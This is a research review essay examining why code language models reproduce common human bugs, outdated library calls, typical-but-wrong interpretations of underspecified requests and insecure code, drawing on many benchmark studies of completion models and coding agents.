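Every line in the collection is one that somebody got wrong, and such bugs occur only about once in 1,600 lines, so a ratio of two to one doesn't mean that these models write bugs twice as often as correct code. The collection overrepresents places where the wrong line is easy to write, and a good predictor of human code should often write it there too. Davinci gave about the same probability to the bugs it reproduced as to the fixes. Larger models did somewhat better. In the CodeGen family, bugs per fix fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as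 the models grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters. This is consistent with the prediction view, because a better model can estimate more accurately which line fits the context.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java defects. For comparison, they chose 546 ordinary lines with the same kind of statement, mostly from the same files. In one case, the original programmer had set `iterator2` from `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

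They compared the first line of each completion with the old bug and with the fix, without running the code. The comparison used a score based on shared characters and the number of edits needed to turn one line into the other. The table shows the results in percent for four of their seven main models and for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they tested separately.

| Model | Exact fix | Exact old bug | Closer to the fix | Closer to the bug | Unlike both | Exact match on ordinary lines |
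|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 10.4 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 27.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 29.9 |

GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 12.27% of the bug-prone cases and in 29.85% of the ordinary ones. Overall, the models' completions resembled the fix about as often as the bug. The models did worst on method calls, where buggy completions outnumbered correct ones by about two to one, and best on variable declarations, where correct ones outnumbered buggy ones by 2.6 to one. A method call often depends on details defined elsewhere, such as the method's exact name and arguments.

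Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the shares they give for individual models average only about 37%, ranging from 15.00% for the open model Gemma-7B to 82.61% for GPT-4o. These shares count a line as a bug only if it resembles the old bug more than the fix. GPT-4 copied the old bug exactly 59 times, which is 38% of its bugs by that definition but 16% of all its lines that didn't count as correct. Nobody ran the lines that resembled neither the bug nor the fix, so some of them may have worked.

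### Did the models memorise the bugs?

Defects4J has been public for years, so a model may have seen both the bug and its fix during training. GPT-4o's results suggest that it had. It reproduced the exact bug in 27.8% of cases on Defects4J but only 6.2% on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that models are less likely to have seen. Exact fixes also fell, from 27.7% to 11.2%. Among completions that resembled the bug more than the fix, the share that were exact copies of the bug fell from 82.61% to about 21%. Gemma's share was 15% on Defects4J and 19% on ConDefects. Short lines may match about 20% of the time by chance or habit, in which case most of the excess in GPT-4o's Defects4J share looks like memorisation.

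Memorisation doesn't explain why correct and buggy completions were about equally common. GPT-4o wrote 0.96 correct or nearly correct lines for each buggy or nearly buggy one on both Defects4J and ConDefects, even though it reproduced fewer exact lines of both kinds on ConDefects.

The dates also count against simple memorisation as an explanation for the one-line bugs. Developers had fixed all of them by February 2019, and the Codex models' training data was collected in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues argue that if the models had seen these projects, they would most likely have seen the fixed versions. However, old versions can survive in copies of the code. The bugs that Davinci reproduced had originally taken developers a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes) to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. The reproduced bugs may have looked right to people too,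 but bugs that survive longer also have more time to spread to other projects.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked the training data directly. They used the same 16,899 bugs and chose models whose training code came wholly or partly from The Stack v2, a public collection: three sizes of StarCoder2, the 4-billion-parameter Mellum and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. To find out whether the collection contained a bug or its fix, they searched a compressed index for matching stretches of 50 characters, not counting spaces. This method can produce false matches, because a matching stretch may not include the few characters that distinguish the bug from the fix, and it can miss slightly altered copies.

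In 67% of the pairs, neither the bug nor the fix appeared in the training data. Where only one appeared, it was more often the fix. All the models still reproduced bugs far more often than fixes, although a model that only repeated its training data should have favoured the fixes. Models were considerably more likely to write a bug if it was in their training data, while having the fix there helped only marginally. Memorisation therefore makes the problem worse, but much of it probably comes from the models' general tendency to predict the code that usually comes next.

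The models did better when judged by their probabilities than by their output, though the result depended partly on the measure. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues scored the buggy and fixed versions by their least probable token, the scores favoured the fix, whether or not the models had seen either version. Another measure, based on how unevenly the probability was spread over the tokens, favoured the bug when the models had seen only the bug.

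### Steering with instructions, comments and labels

If bad code comes from the wrong context, better context should help, and more specific information should help more. The instruction to write correct code gave Codex no information about the task and had little effect. Jesse and colleagues tried more informative additions. They had a separate model write a comment describing the code around the missing line, and added the comment to the prompt. The model wrote one version from the fixed line and another from the buggy line. They also tried a hint that the code contained a bug, and a prompt that included a bug and its fix. The figures are for Davinci.

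| Added to the prompt | Known bugs | Known fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Comment made from the fixed line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Comment made from the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| Hint about a bug | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| A bug and its fix | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

Each addition improved the ratio of fixes to bugs but also made Davinci reproduce more bugs. The additions mainly reduced the number of lines that matched neither the buggy nor the fixed version. With a comment made from the fixed line, Davinci wrote 127% more fixes and 20% more bugs.

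The comment that worked best also contained information from the answer, and a developer who could describe the correct line that well might not have made the mistake. Comments made from the buggy line help test whether that information explains the improvement. In the CodeGen and PolyCoder families, these comments increased the number of bugs per fix by 13% to 19%, as one would expect if a model writes code that fits the comment. Both Codex models still improved, so part of their improvement must come from something other than a correct description. Jesse and colleagues suggest that a relevant comment leads Codex to draw on well-commented code, which may be better code, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

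Quality labels would act earlier, during training. Chen and colleagues proposed them only as future work, along with removing buggy code from the training data and fine-tuning on bug-free code. They doubted that people could write a bug-free dataset by hand, because most people find it hard to avoid bugs, and suggested filtering existing code with automatic analysis instead. They did fine-tune one version of Codex on correctly implemented standalone functions, which raised its pass@1 on HumanEval from 28.8% to 37.7%. But HumanEval also consists of standalone functions, so the improvement may have come from practice on similar tasks as much as from the quality of the code.

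Choosing among several completions did little to avoid bugs on bug-prone lines. Guo and colleagues tried a majority vote, asked a model to pick the best candidate, and trained another model to recognise defective lines. Among the selected lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version, about half still resembled the buggy one. A majority vote picks the most typical completion, so it can't remove a typical error.

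Newer models may respond better to a plain instruction than Codex did. *C3-Bench* (2026) tested more than 40 models on 2,195 code-completion tasks, each with an instruction to follow, and found substantial differences between open-source and advanced proprietary models. But it didn't include flawed surrounding code, and it is easier to check whether a model followed an instruction about what to write than whether it followed one to avoid mistakes.

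### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and agentic models

Codex, CodeGen and InCoder learned only to predict or fill in text. If the persona account is right, bugs in the user's code should affect post-trained models less than they affect these three.

The Defects4J results are only indirect evidence on this question, because the context wasn't flawed. Guo and colleagues explicitly asked the chat models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to continue the code. GPT-3.5 came closer to the fix in 226 cases and closer to the bug in 178. CodeLlama, a base model, came closer to the fix in 133 cases and closer to the bug in 147. GPT-4o did only slightly better than CodeLlama by this measure, with 177 cases closer to the fix and 184 closer to the bug, so post-training didn't reliably make the models avoid known human errors.

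DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which should give it a chance to detect that the obvious line is wrong. Its figures were 192 and 178, between those of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. On ordinary lines, it matched the existing code exactly in 29.85% of cases, the same share as GPT-4. Reasoning may help less here than elsewhere because the model was given only the code before the line, with no description of what the line should do.

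More recent models also leave existing flaws in place when they could correct them. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) asked models to adapt a piece of reused code that didn't quite fit its new surroundings. In one example, Kimi-K2 overlooked a semicolon missing from a returned value, although neighbouring methods showed the correct format. In another, Qwen3 kept a check for a standard deviation of zero, although the function that computes it can also return `None`. When asked to explain itself, Qwen3 replied that the code it had received was correct and needed no changes. In one other case, a model found and fixed the bug when asked for an explanation.

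In these examples, the surrounding code was sound and the flaw was in the piece the model had to adapt. If the models had simply matched the quality of their context, the sound code should have helped them. Accepting a plausible line without checking it against the rest of the file is a different failure from writing new bugs to match old ones, though it harms the user as much. The examples don't show how common these failures are.

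The Codex comparison gave the model the same task after clean code and after buggy code. None of these studies repeats it on a chat or reasoning model, so they can't establish whether the effect of surrounding buggy code has shrunk or disappeared. They do show that two related problems persisted despite post-training and reasoning, at least in models up to 2025. The models still repeated mistakes that people commonly make and left plausible flaws uncorrected.

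Unlike the models in the completion experiments, coding agents can run their code and go back to change earlier lines. If an agent tested the bank-balance function, the test would fail, and the agent could then replace the minus with a plus. The bug in the planet function is harder to catch because the function passes a test with Jupiter and Neptune. Testing would expose the bug only if somebody, or the agent itself, had also written a test with the planets in the opposite order.

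## Do models fail when the correct code is unusual?

The prediction view implies that a model will tend to miss a correct answer that people rarely write. This is difficult to test because whatever makes code rare often makes it harder to write too. Rare code may solve a harder problem or belong to a poorly documented library, so a model that fails to write it may simply lack the skill. A fair test keeps the difficulty of the task fixed and changes only how probable the right answer is.

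McCoy and colleagues did this with tasks that have a fixed procedure and a single right answer. In a shift cipher, for example, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" with a shift of one becomes "dbu". Decoding a message means moving each letter back, which takes as many steps for unrelated words as for a sensible sentence of the same length. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

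How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text, it gave a fluent but wrong sentence with the right number of words: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Part of this gap may arise because the model's knowledge of typical text helps it with probable answers, rather than because it hurts with improbable ones. A model that misreads one letter of "beginning" can correct it from the rest of the sentence, but it has little context to use when the words are unrelated. Under either explanation, the model relies on what people usually write as well as on the cipher, as Bayes' rule would lead one to expect.

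*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

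On rare versions of common tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models. It was correct 99.9% of the time when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. Differences can be hard to detect when scores are this close to 100%, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of probability but had not removed it.

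### When two functions exchange names

Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to make the usual code wrong while leaving the task the same. This short program follows the pattern of their example and has the correct last line:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_count(items):
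    """Write the number of items to the screen."""
    len(print(items))
```

The first line swaps the names `len` and `print`, so `print` now returns a length and `len` writes to the screen. `len(print(items))` therefore matches the description. The usual `print(len(items))` would write out the items and then fail, because `len(items)` now returns `None`, which has no length.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public repositories, each with a description and at least two built-in functions. They added a line at the top that swapped two of these built-ins, so the function's original body was now wrong unless the two names were exchanged. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the original body and the corrected one. Every model they tested gave the wrong body the higher probability every time.

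Larger models generally didn't do better. In the GPT-3, InstructGPT and OPT families of text models, the preference for the wrong body tended to get stronger with size. In the CodeGen family of code models, it stayed about the same. Codex seemed to improve with size, but the researchers had only two Codex models, so this may be a coincidence.

The prediction view does not easily explain the result for text models, because it suggests that better predictors should more easily recognise when a request calls for a rare answer. One possible explanation is that larger models also learn more precisely how rare the answer is. Suppose that, without the swap line, a small model gives the usual body 50 times the probability of the swapped one, and that the swap line divides this ratio by 2, leaving 25. If a larger model starts with a ratio of 1,000 and the swap line divides it by 5, the ratio is still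 200. The larger model then favours the usual body more strongly, even though it makes better use of the swap line. These numbers are invented, but the training data would favour such a pattern, because it contains a great many examples of `print(len(x))` and hardly any of swapped built-ins.

The models could also have responded to the swap and still scored zero, because the score only counts cases where the correct body is more probable than the wrong one. The first line could have made the correct body a thousand times more likely and still left it less likely than the wrong one.

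The researchers couldn't obtain these probabilities for chat models, so they showed the models both programs and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also tried hinting at the solution over several rounds of conversation with ChatGPT and GPT-4, without success.

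### Familiar symbols with new meanings

These models are now several generations old. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of newer models that involved reading code rather than writing it. Each model was given a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for how the language works, and had to give the final values of the program's variables.

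In one condition, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, and models could get their meanings only from the rules. The swapped operators should be harder than the unknown letters if the usual meanings interfere, but not if models merely have trouble with new rules.

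The table shows the percentage of correct answers under one of the two rule notations used. People wrote the short programs, which had a median of 19 lines, and a program randomly generated the long ones, which had a median of 794 lines.

| Programs | Model | Usual rules | Unknown letters | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| Short | o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
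| Short | GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Short | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| Long | GPT-5-mini | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| Long | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 49 | 26 |

Most models did much worse with swapped operators than with unknown letters, although the unknown letters made the programs nearly twice as long in tokens. Most of the models could match the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation itself was probably not the problem. But the size of the effect can depend heavily on the notation. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, scored 71% with swapped operators under one notation and 7% under the other.

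Gemini 2.5 Pro could set aside the usual meanings of operators in short programs, but it gave far fewer correct answers for long ones. Occasional lapses could explain this, since a model with a 1% chance of falling back on the usual meaning at each operation would have only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred operations without a lapse. Long programs were also hard for it under the usual rules, so the swapped meanings account for only part of the decline.

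*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) applies the same two alterations to another reading task, in which models predict the number a program returns when it ends. Reading tests like these probably overstate the problem for programmers who work with a model, because a programmer can usually run the code and see that the result is wrong.

### Outdated library calls

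Few programmers swap `len` and `print`, but many use libraries whose functions change. When a library's developers want people to stop using a function, they deprecate it. The function still works, but a later version may remove it. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021. The public code used to train models contains both old and new calls.

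In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 replacements for deprecated calls from eight Python libraries. In public repositories, they found 9,022 functions that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line, using greedy decoding.

The code before the cut strongly affected which call the models wrote. When the original function used the deprecated call, the models wrote the deprecated version 70% to 90% of the time. When it used the replacement, they wrote the deprecated version 9% to 18% of the time. These percentages count only the completions that contained one of the two calls, which made up 9% to 23% of all completions, depending on the model.

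The correct code wasn't rare overall in this test, because replacements outnumbered deprecated calls by about two to one. Deprecated calls made up 32% of the collection and, depending on the model, 25% to 37% of the relevant completions. A model that reproduces the frequencies in public code would give roughly this result, though the frequencies in the training data may have been different. Which call was typical depended on the prompt's context. The result therefore gives more support to the prediction that outdated code leads to more outdated code than to the prediction about rare answers.

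The comparison wasn't controlled, however, because the outdated and current prompts came from different functions, and the names in the two groups overlapped by only 27% on average. Wang and colleagues can't tell which of these differences led a model to produce the old call. A stricter test would take a single function and change only one other call from its old form to its new one.

The models wrote deprecated calls more often when the surrounding code gave them fewer clues about which call to use. In PyTorch, where many linear algebra functions had only moved to a new package, most models wrote the deprecated call about 50% to 70% of the time. In NumPy and scikit-learn, where the surrounding code had changed more, the rate was generally around 20% or lower.

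The models could often use the new call once they had its name. When Wang and colleagues replaced the deprecated name with the new one and let the model write the rest of the line, they fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls that the open models had written. But this method needs an up-to-date list of replacements, and a model can't have learned about changes made to a library after its training. The researchers also counted every deprecated call as a problem, although someone maintaining a project that depends on an old version of the library would want the old call.

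### Languages that few people use

Sharma and Chopra (2026) made the correct code unusual in *EsoLang-Bench* by asking models to program in five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities rather than for practical work. They wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, counting vowels or finding prime numbers. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid. Shakespeare programs look like plays. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda has no variables. Brainfuck has eight commands of one character each. Adding one number to another is `a = a + b` in Python, but in Brainfuck it might be `[<+>-]`, a loop that repeatedly takes one from the current memory cell and adds one to the cell on its left.

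GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. For the esoteric languages, the researchers gave each model full documentation and tried five methods. Some methods included worked examples or up to five rounds in which the model saw its test results and revised its program. For each language, the table shows the best result from any model and method, and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with the language's name.

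| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

No model solved a problem outside the 20 easiest. Generating eight programs instead of one barely helped. Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples added 0.8 percentage points on average. That figure matches the change in the best score for each language. Averaged over all five models, the gain in their results is only about 0.25 points.

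Examples may help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages and found that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct code, but far less than in common languages. One of the four was Pyth, a very compact relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

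### Rare or just difficult?

EsoLang-Bench uses the same problems in every language, but they are harder to solve in some languages than in others. A Python programmer can sort a list with one function call, while a Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of every memory cell by hand. The benchmark therefore changes both how rare the correct code is and how hard it is to write. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this and describe the languages as "exotic by design".

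They argue that rarity is still the main cause. Difficulty alone shouldn't push scores close to zero, they say, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on long-standing results in mathematics. They also point out that models do well in less common but practical languages such as Rust. But a hard proof and a long Brainfuck program are difficult in different ways, and some of the mathematical results came from systems that could test many candidates automatically. Rust is also much closer to mainstream languages than Brainfuck is.

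The repository counts don't support their explanation either. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower best score, and Whitespace has more than ten times as many as Shakespeare but a score of zero. Most programs at least ran in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which Sharma and Chopra class as better documented, while most didn't in the languages they class as rarer. But those rarer languages include Whitespace, which has more repositories than Befunge-98. The results don't show an effect of rarity, though with only five languages, other differences between them could easily hide one.

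The score of zero in Whitespace may partly reflect the required answer format. The models often added visible text, such as an introduction or code block markers, and the benchmark's interpreter rejected any program that contained visible characters, even though they have no effect under the benchmark's own description of the language. A more lenient interpreter might not have helped much, because it would have treated the spaces and line breaks in an introduction as commands.

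One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, so the documentation was enough for a person who could test each attempt. A model making a single attempt couldn't test its code. The researchers say that proving rarity is the cause would require varying the amount of training data for an invented language while keeping its syntax equally complex, which they haven't done.

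### The same problems with tools

By mid-2026, some coding agents could solve nearly all of these problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session and could reuse its earlier files. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its first row gives the earlier result for GPT-5.4 without tools.

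| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one attempt, no tools | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
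| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Both GPT-5.4 rows use the same model at its highest reasoning setting, so extra training on these languages can't explain the difference. Access to an interpreter alone doesn't explain it either. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench project page, Codex (the coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name) had an interpreter and solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. The weaker agents in the table also had unlimited runs and still failed most of the problems outside Whitespace.

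The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the required Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, although nobody had told them to. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program to add two numbers, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program of 24,500 bytes. In Python it could name memory cells and reuse functions, while a person or model writing Brainfuck directly has to remember where each value is stored.

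When the researchers prohibited such generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 had solved only two in a single attempt without tools, so running and revising the code accounts for some of the improvement, and the generators for much of the rest. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse with Rust.

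This is compatible with the prediction view, because the agents produced these very unusual programs largely by writing Python to generate them, and Python is the kind of code they had seen most. That doesn't show they chose Python because it was familiar, since a human programmer would also rather write a generator than edit 24,500 bytes of symbols. Rarity also seems to matter less here than the design of the language. Brainfuck has far more public code than Whitespace, but four of the six agents solved 15% or less of the problems in Brainfuck, while four solved more than 85% in Whitespace and a fifth solved 81%.

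Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the weaker agents had failed because they didn't think of using a generator. Written advice describing the strategy made little difference. With a small library of Python helper functions that contained no solutions, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, up from 5. Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. The library may have helped by making the right kind of program a more likely continuation, or by doing the hardest part of the work. Giving the agents Python code that looks equally familiar but does less of the work could separate these explanations.

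## What do models write when the request leaves something unsaid?

The prediction view implies that a model will fill a gap in a request with the most common reading. Suppose many users ask for a function that removes duplicate customer records, and none of them says which copy to keep. Of these users, 90% want the first copy and 10% want the last. The requests are identical, so the model can't tell the two groups apart. Its best guess is to keep the first copy, which is always wrong for the 10% who want the last.

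A more capable model may estimate the 90% more accurately and write a cleaner function, but it does no better at supplying what the request left unsaid, because that information still isn't in its context.

Choosing the common option works less well as the number of unstated choices grows. If a request leaves ten independent choices open, and 90% of users want the common option for each, a model that always picks the common option will write exactly the right program for only about 35% of users.

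Surrounding files sometimes contain clues to what the request leaves out. Suppose the user's code sorts the records by date before calling the function, and people who want the last copy are nine times as likely to have such code as people who want the first. The odds in favour of the first copy then drop from 9:1 to even. Without such a clue, the model has to rely on what was common among the people who wrote its training files, who may want different things from the model's users.

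### Constraints that nobody could see

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 short Python problems and removed some of the requirements from each description. They wrote one "stated" test that a program could pass by following the shortened description, and up to three hidden tests for the requirements they had removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem. (The paper's text says the models also saw the stated test, but the prompt printed in its appendix contains only the description.)

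Claude's solutions passed the stated test 94.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1's 92.7%. On average across problems, 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one hidden constraint. With so few problems, the 95% intervals are wide (40.4% to 68.1% for Claude and 50.0% to 76.5% for GPT-4.1), so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

Claude produced at least one passing solution for 47 of the 49 problems. In 45 of those 47, either every passing solution broke a hidden constraint or none did. For GPT-4.1, the same was true of 42 out of 46. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. If a model had put 80% of its probability on one reading and 20% on another, five solutions would have agreed only about a third of the time. For five solutions to agree in 90% of problems, the model would need to put about 98%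 on one reading. Claude broke a constraint every time on 25 problems, and GPT-4.1 did so on the same 25 and two more.

We would expect this if both models fill gaps with the same common interpretation. But they would also both fail on any constraint that was impossible to guess, as some were. The table shows the four examples that Haing and colleagues describe in detail.

| Shortened request | Requirement removed | Passing solutions that broke it |
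|---|---|---|
| Return the prime factors of an integer | List them in ascending order | None |
| Return the unique elements in a list | List them in ascending order | All |
| Return a sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers | Sort in descending order if the first and last elements add up to an even number | All |
| Swap the case of each letter, leaving other characters unchanged | If there are no letters, return the string reversed | All |

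When asked for prime factors, the models met the unstated requirement of ascending order because the usual method tries small divisors first. They failed the same requirement when asked to remove duplicates from a list, because the usual ways of doing that don't sort it. In both cases the models wrote typical code, which matched the hidden intent only when typical code happened to produce sorted output.

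No reader could have guessed the rule about even sums. A programmer who received that request would sort the list in ascending order, as the models did. The last example is worse, because the hidden requirement contradicts the request. A program that leaves other characters unchanged must return "1234" for that input, but the hidden test requires "4321".

The headline figures combine wrong guesses about details a reader might have guessed with failures caused by missing information that nobody could have supplied. They therefore don't mean that the models misread more than half of the requests. Leaving out the two unguessable examples lowers Claude's figure only to 52.4%, but Haing and colleagues don't sort the remaining problems this way. One person decided what each request was meant to say, and Haing and colleagues describe the result as one reasonable interpretation rather than the truth.

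*ClarEval* (2026) reports an even larger drop, which warrants the same caution. GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the tasks when they were ambiguous and 89.02% once the ambiguities were resolved. The size of such a gap depends on how much necessary information the researchers withheld. To find out how well models guess, researchers would have to give the same shortened requests to human programmers and compare the results.

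### Default libraries and languages

Requests often leave out which library or programming language to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examines what eight models from 2024 or earlier choose in that case. The study first collected three responses from each model to each of 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The numerical library NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

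This suggests a habit, but the number probably exaggerates it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, although the preferences were similar when the researchers varied this instruction. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so using NumPy isn't necessarily wrong when the reference doesn't. Twist and colleagues also point out that each model used only 32 to 39 of the thousands of libraries in regular use. But the reference solutions to all 525 tasks used only 34.

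In two comparisons, the models favoured the older library over a newer one. For data tables, they used pandas, first released in 2010, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. For new web server projects, they used Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%. A library that has been popular for longer appears in more code, so a predictor should favour it, even if many programmers starting a project today would choose the newer one.

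To test which programming languages models choose, the researchers picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most frequent choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python every time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used Java or C++.

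Python's share of existing code can't fully explain this, because the models used Python for 90% to 97% of ordinary benchmark problems, far more than its share of public code. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers favour Python when they select training data or during post-training. Models may also learn which language usually follows a particular kind of request. The published solutions for one benchmark, AixBench, are in Java. Its prompts didn't mention Java, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it for 53.5% of the tasks, compared with 7.3% across all benchmarks. Something in the task descriptions must have made Java more likely, as we would expect if models predict typical code.

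The models often recommended different languages and libraries from the ones they used. When the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for the five projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For libraries, rankings and use were significantly correlated in 9 of 40 cases. People discussing languages for a trading platform often recommend C++, but people who post short starting code often write it in Python, so a model that predicts both kinds of text well will recommend one language and use another.

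If the user would have preferred the recommended language, this mismatch resembles intent misalignment as Chen and colleagues defined it, because the model could name that language but didn't use it. But the recommendation doesn't prove that the model could have written the project well in that language, and some users who want a first draft may prefer Python even for a trading platform.

Defaults matter less in an existing project, because most of the libraries have already been chosen and the agent can see them in the project's files. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. The agents imported a broad range of libraries that followed the norms of each language, such as React in TypeScript and Kubernetes packages in Go. When they added a library that was new to the project, it was mostly for testing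 or development.

### Security as an unstated requirement

People who ask for a login page rarely add that strangers shouldn't be able to log in. They take security for granted, and ordinary tests don't check for it, because an insecure program usually works well for honest users.

For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 features from open-source Python projects, each of which a human programmer had once written with a security flaw that was later fixed. They removed each feature, asked coding agents to write it again from a description of what it should do, and tested the results separately for function and security. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent produced working code for 57.0% of the features, but almost 80% of those working solutions were vulnerable, so only 11.8% of the features had code that was both working and secure.

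In one case, the agent had to write the password-checking function for Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every check takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could measure the response times and work out which usernames exist. Most programmers who didn't have this attack in mind would also write the shorter version.

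If models predict typical code, we should expect a high failure rate on these features, because a person wrote insecure code for each one. As with the collections of one-line bugs, the rate is weak evidence of how often agents write insecure code in general. Zhao and colleagues also didn't ask other programmers to write the same features, so it isn't clear whether people would do better.

More recent models write working code much more often, but most of it is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mention security. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1% of the tasks.

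One task required a program to read uploaded files in YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's ordinary loading command, which was the shortest way to call the library. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because the ordinary command lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, and an attacker can exploit this. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe option and passed all the tests.

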